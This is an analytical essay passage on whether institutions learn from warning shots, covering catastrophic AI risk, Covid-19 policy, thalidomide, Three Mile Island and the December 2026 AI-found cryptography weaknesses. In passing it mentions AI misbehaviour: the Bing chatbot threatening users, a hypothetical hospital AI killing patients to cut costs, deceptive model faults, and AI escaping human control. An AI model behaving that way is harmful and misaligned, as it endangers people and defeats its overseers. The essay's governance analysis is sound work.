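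Even that ratio may be too generous because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only by the cases that survived it. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, any historian would find a record without one, however high the risk had been. On one view, the absence of nuclear war would then be no evidence about the risk, though philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who could record them, so the record still provides some evidence. For a danger that would kill everyone, such as the worst outcomes of losing control of AI, the number of past catastrophes on record is always zero, however careful or reckless people have been.

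Near misses are less affected by this bias because people survive to record them. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the alarm as false. He was right, but he later put the odds that it had been real at about fifty-fifty.

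## Do institutions correct course after a warning?

A near miss like Petrov's makes the world safer only if people change something afterwards. In AI governance, a warning shot is a limited incident that shows a larger danger is real while there is still time to act. If institutions behave differently after a warning shot, their earlier record predicts little about how they will handle catastrophic risks. Shah expects institutions to change, while Yudkowsky's law of continued failure implies that the worst of them will not.

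The bad record on current AI harms matters much more if it also predicts how institutions behave after a warning. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a usable warning about catastrophic AI risk, and that institutions would have a 70% chance of coping after one but only a 20% chance without one. Their overall chance of coping is 50% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2). If the record leads us to halve only the 20%, the overall chance falls to 46%. If we halve the 70% as well, it falls to 25%.

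### The 2020 exchange about Covid-19

Covid-19 tested whether governments would correct course after a warning. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna listed three advantages people expect from a gradual takeoff. Institutions can learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. She thought the pandemic had offered all three advantages and that most institutions had wasted them.

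Health officials had learned from the 2003 SARS outbreak, but those lessons did not transfer well to Covid-19, because people without symptoms could spread it. Western governments had at least a month while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stockpile protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Krakovna expected the same with AI, because people who urge early action look panicky and those who dismiss the danger look prudent. She doubted that a gradual takeoff would be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions became more competent.

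Shah replied that AI differs from the pandemic in three ways. First, the pandemic brought new problems, such as worldwide shortages of supplies, whereas he expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI grew more powerful. Second, most institutions took about two months to act on Covid-19, from mid-January to mid-March, and they would have years to act on AI. Third, developers can prevent misalignment by not deploying a dangerous system, while governments can't stop new diseases from appearing and have to limit the damage.

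Shah soon gave up part of this argument. Another commenter pointed out that governments had mishandled problems that people already understood, and that some countries had done well with the same information. Shah accepted that the newness of the problems therefore did not explain the failure. He also acknowledged that AI might never produce the sense of crisis that made governments act in March. Krakovna disputed the last difference too, because governments can make pandemics less likely by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed, but said they could not hope to eliminate pandemics that way.

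The computer scientist Wei Dai expected AI risk to become politicized, so that a dangerous AI system would easily find human allies who would obstruct an effective response. He thought preventing this would take large reforms of democratic politics, which many people had already tried and failed to achieve. Dai was already pessimistic before the pandemic, which he said mainly gave him a clearer picture of how coordination would fail. Krakovna said the pandemic only slightly changed her estimate of the risk.

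Shah also remarked that a pure outside view, which forecasts from how past crises went and ignores the details of AI, would predict serious but limited damage rather than extinction, since humanity had cut deaths from Covid-19 to a fraction of what they could have been. He did not accept this reasoning, but offered it to people who predict failure on AI by listing civilisation's other failures. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* later made a similar forecast in earnest, arguing that the median outcome is what usually happens. A commenter asked what would follow if humanity also died in the median outcome. The outside view is more useful for AI-assisted attacks, where a better response means fewer deaths, than for a permanent loss of control, which a single system could cause.

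### What governments did about the next pandemic

Shah's two months is how long governments took to impose emergency measures. Preventing another pandemic is closer to what he hoped people would do about AI, and it has gone much more slowly. Soares judged that his practice run, with its hoped-for ban on gain-of-function research, had achieved approximately nothing. Events since late 2022 make it possible to check that verdict.

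The US government then took some action. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens in countries such as China. In May 2024 the Biden administration published stricter rules for American laboratories, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace them. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until officials had written a new policy.

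The National Institutes of Health halted dozens of projects that summer. But the White House missed its own deadline of early September 2025 for the new policy, so researchers faced a ban without settled rules on what it covered. The order also works mainly through federal grants, and other governments and private companies can still fund the research. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) acknowledged in *Will there be warning shots?* that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, but saw little or no coordination worldwide.

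The main international result is the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement. Member states adopted it in May 2025 after more than three years of talks, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. It covers prevention, supplies and the sharing of vaccines, but does not ban any research. The hardest question was how countries that share samples of a new pathogen would get the vaccines made from them. Negotiators left that to an annex, which had to be settled before any country could sign. The United States had announced its withdrawal from the organisation and took no part in the final talks.

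Money was also harder to get than support in principle. Legislators removed about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending bill. Donors promised about $2 billion to a new Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in its first two years, although the bank and the World Health Organization had estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the kind that companies had developed fastest against Covid-19.

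"Approximately nothing" therefore understates the change in American policy, but it is about right for a worldwide ban. Politics probably helped to cause the American order as well as delay it, since Trump's officials blamed the pandemic on a leak from a Chinese laboratory. Dai had feared that politicization would prevent a response. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and the next president can revoke it.

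In a later comment on her post, Krakovna thought governments had generally acted faster against the Omicron variant than against the original coronavirus. This gave her some hope that institutions get better with practice, at least at handling warnings like those they have already faced. Governments still repeated mistakes. For example, Britain and Canada restricted travel to keep Omicron out after it was already spreading inside their borders.

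### Disasters that changed the rules quickly

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. Its West German maker withdrew it in November 1961. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. The Washington Post told her story in July 1962, and less than three months later President Kennedy signed a new drug law. The law required companies to show through controlled studies that a drug worked, and to get the agency's explicit approval before selling it.

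Congress could move this fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill, which dealt largely with prices and had stalled. The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Legislators used the scandal to pass the bill they had ready, and it turned out to be useful. West Germany had thousands of victims but did not enact a comparable approval system until 1976.

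In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and nobody is known to have died from it. A presidential commission reported in October, and in December the nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect each other's plants. The federal regulator demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year.

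The companies had a strong motive to police one another, because another meltdown anywhere could have led the government to close all their plants. Frontier AI developers may be in a similar position. If one company's model caused a disaster, the public would probably not distinguish carefully between that company and its rivals.

But the industry had already had a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could be much worse, but the company did not send other plants new instructions before the accident in Pennsylvania.

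Biology also offers an example of a quick response. In mid-2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October, the government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause three years later.

| Warning | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, in the United States | Drug companies must prove that drugs work | Under 3 months from the newspaper story |
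| Thalidomide, in West Germany | Comparable approval system | About 15 years |
| Davis-Besse near miss | No new instructions to other plants | None in the 18 months before Three Mile Island |
| Three Mile Island | Inspections by the industry, stricter regulation | 9 months to found the institute |
| Laboratory accidents of 2014 | Pause in US funding, later lifted | About 4 months |
| Covid-19 | US order on gain-of-function funding | Over 5 years |

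The number of victims hardly explains why some responses were faster than others. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and Three Mile Island may have killed nobody. The fast responses came from bodies that did not need other countries to agree and already had either authority over the problem or a measure prepared. We can't infer from famous cases like these how often warnings work, but they do show that institutions sometimes learn from them.

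### What a warning needs

In 2026 a group of researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI proposed conditions for a successful warning shot:

- It is likely to happen at all.
- It is timely, so that people can still prevent the larger disaster.
- It is visceral, meaning that it makes a strong impression.
- It is sudden, because people get used to slow changes.
- It is unexpected enough to change somebody's mind.
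- People attribute it to AI.
- It turns them against further AI development, instead of making them want more AI for defence.
- A suitable policy is ready, with well-placed people to argue for it.

Two cyberattacks that predate AI agents illustrate the third condition. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which made an impression on security experts but few others. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but did not reach the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

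An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral and sudden, but it might be hard to trace to AI. Scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from, and they would have even more trouble showing that a model had helped someone design a virus. A terrorist could divide the work among several accounts or run a model privately. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop vaccines and monitor outbreaks.

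If each of the first seven conditions has a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, any one warning has only about an 8% chance of meeting all seven. But there may be many warnings, and with ten independent ones, the chance that at least one meets all seven is about 58%. The warnings probably wouldn't be independent, though, since the same governments would receive all ten. The conditions are also hard to meet because the researchers count only a response that restrains AI development. If a country reacted to an AI-made virus with better masks and screening of synthetic DNA, they would not count it, although Kapoor and Narayanan would consider those measures the right response.

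A more basic objection is that people first have to recognise a warning. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from an event. By definition nothing terrible happened, so they can just as easily conclude that the danger was exaggerated. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many found it funny because it could not carry out its threats. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and people got used to it. Anyone who expects early chatbots to misbehave whether or not later ones will be dangerous should treat such an incident as almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio near 1).

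Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, imagined a hospital AI that kills thousands of intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. Each hospital would first report its own deaths and blame a power cut or a bad software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and some people might debate whether the patients should have been kept alive. She concluded that people will not recognize an incident as a warning unless campaigners have explained the danger beforehand.

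Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The disasters that people survive will come from weaker AI, and companies may draw other lessons from them. After an AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, companies could argue for building better defensive AI faster. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a limited disaster could still lead to a ban if politicians had already prepared one. They cite the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, which people in the government had already wanted and which had little to do with who carried out the attacks.

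They also question whether developers could learn from an accident even if they took it seriously. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause: damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers cannot usually trace bad behaviour inside a model this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This is a strong argument about deception and other faults in the models. It applies less to the surrounding safeguards, where engineers can find and repair failures such as the setup error that connected Claude's security tests to the internet.

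### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The researchers who proposed the eight conditions listed broken encryption among other possible warning shots. A milder version came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users will have to switch algorithms.

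The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that the centre's technology chief confirmed it was new and valid. The public still does not know which algorithms are affected.

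On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. In a joint statement that day, ONCD, NSA and CISA, the main US agencies for cybersecurity, said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the faster switch within hours. A day later NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

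Officials could respond this fast because the replacement already existed. NIST had started looking for new algorithms in 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024. The standards rest on different mathematics, so the newly discovered weaknesses do not affect them. Officials also had a timetable. Otto (2026) explains in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that new national security systems already had to use the new algorithms from January 2027. Officials only had to tell people to carry out an existing plan sooner. If the same discovery had come in 2015, they would have had to either announce a danger they could not yet fix or keep quiet.

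Cryptographers had prepared for quantum computers, and the preparation turned out to help against AI. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. But a standard is useful only once people have installed it:

years to finish switching + years the data must stay secret < years until attackers can break the old encryption

Suppose a hospital finishes switching to quantum-resistant encryption in 2030 and its records must stay private for 20 years. The old encryption has to hold until 2050, because an attacker can copy the last records sent under it and wait for a way to decrypt them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA warned adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

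The agencies coordinated better than they communicated. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a "chaotic rollout" that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while the price of bitcoin plunged. Unrelated research on the new standards, which Anthropic had published two days before the NSA's warning, added to the confusion. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that without details, organisations will rush an upgrade that needs careful testing and cause failures of their own. It is too early to know how many organisations will switch, since the first week brought mostly announcements.

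*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Geo News, cites sources who say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October. The agency is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at important findings. So three competitors halted a line of research when a government agency asked all of them to, which is more than companies had managed through voluntary promises to pause.

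The pause is narrow, however, and doesn't affect their main products. Codebreaking is also part of the NSA's job, so it may want to use the findings itself as well as keep them from others. Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research anyway, and one of the Reuters sources noted that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

The disclosures met some of the listed conditions, since they were timely and the companies themselves attributed the discoveries to their models. They were not very visceral, because no bank had lost its customers' money, and they led more to better defences than to hostility towards AI. Institutions acted anyway, which suggests that a ready remedy can make up for the lack of victims. No such remedy exists yet for AI that escapes human control. A government with equally good evidence of that danger could order companies to stop, but it could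 not tell them which safer system to install instead.
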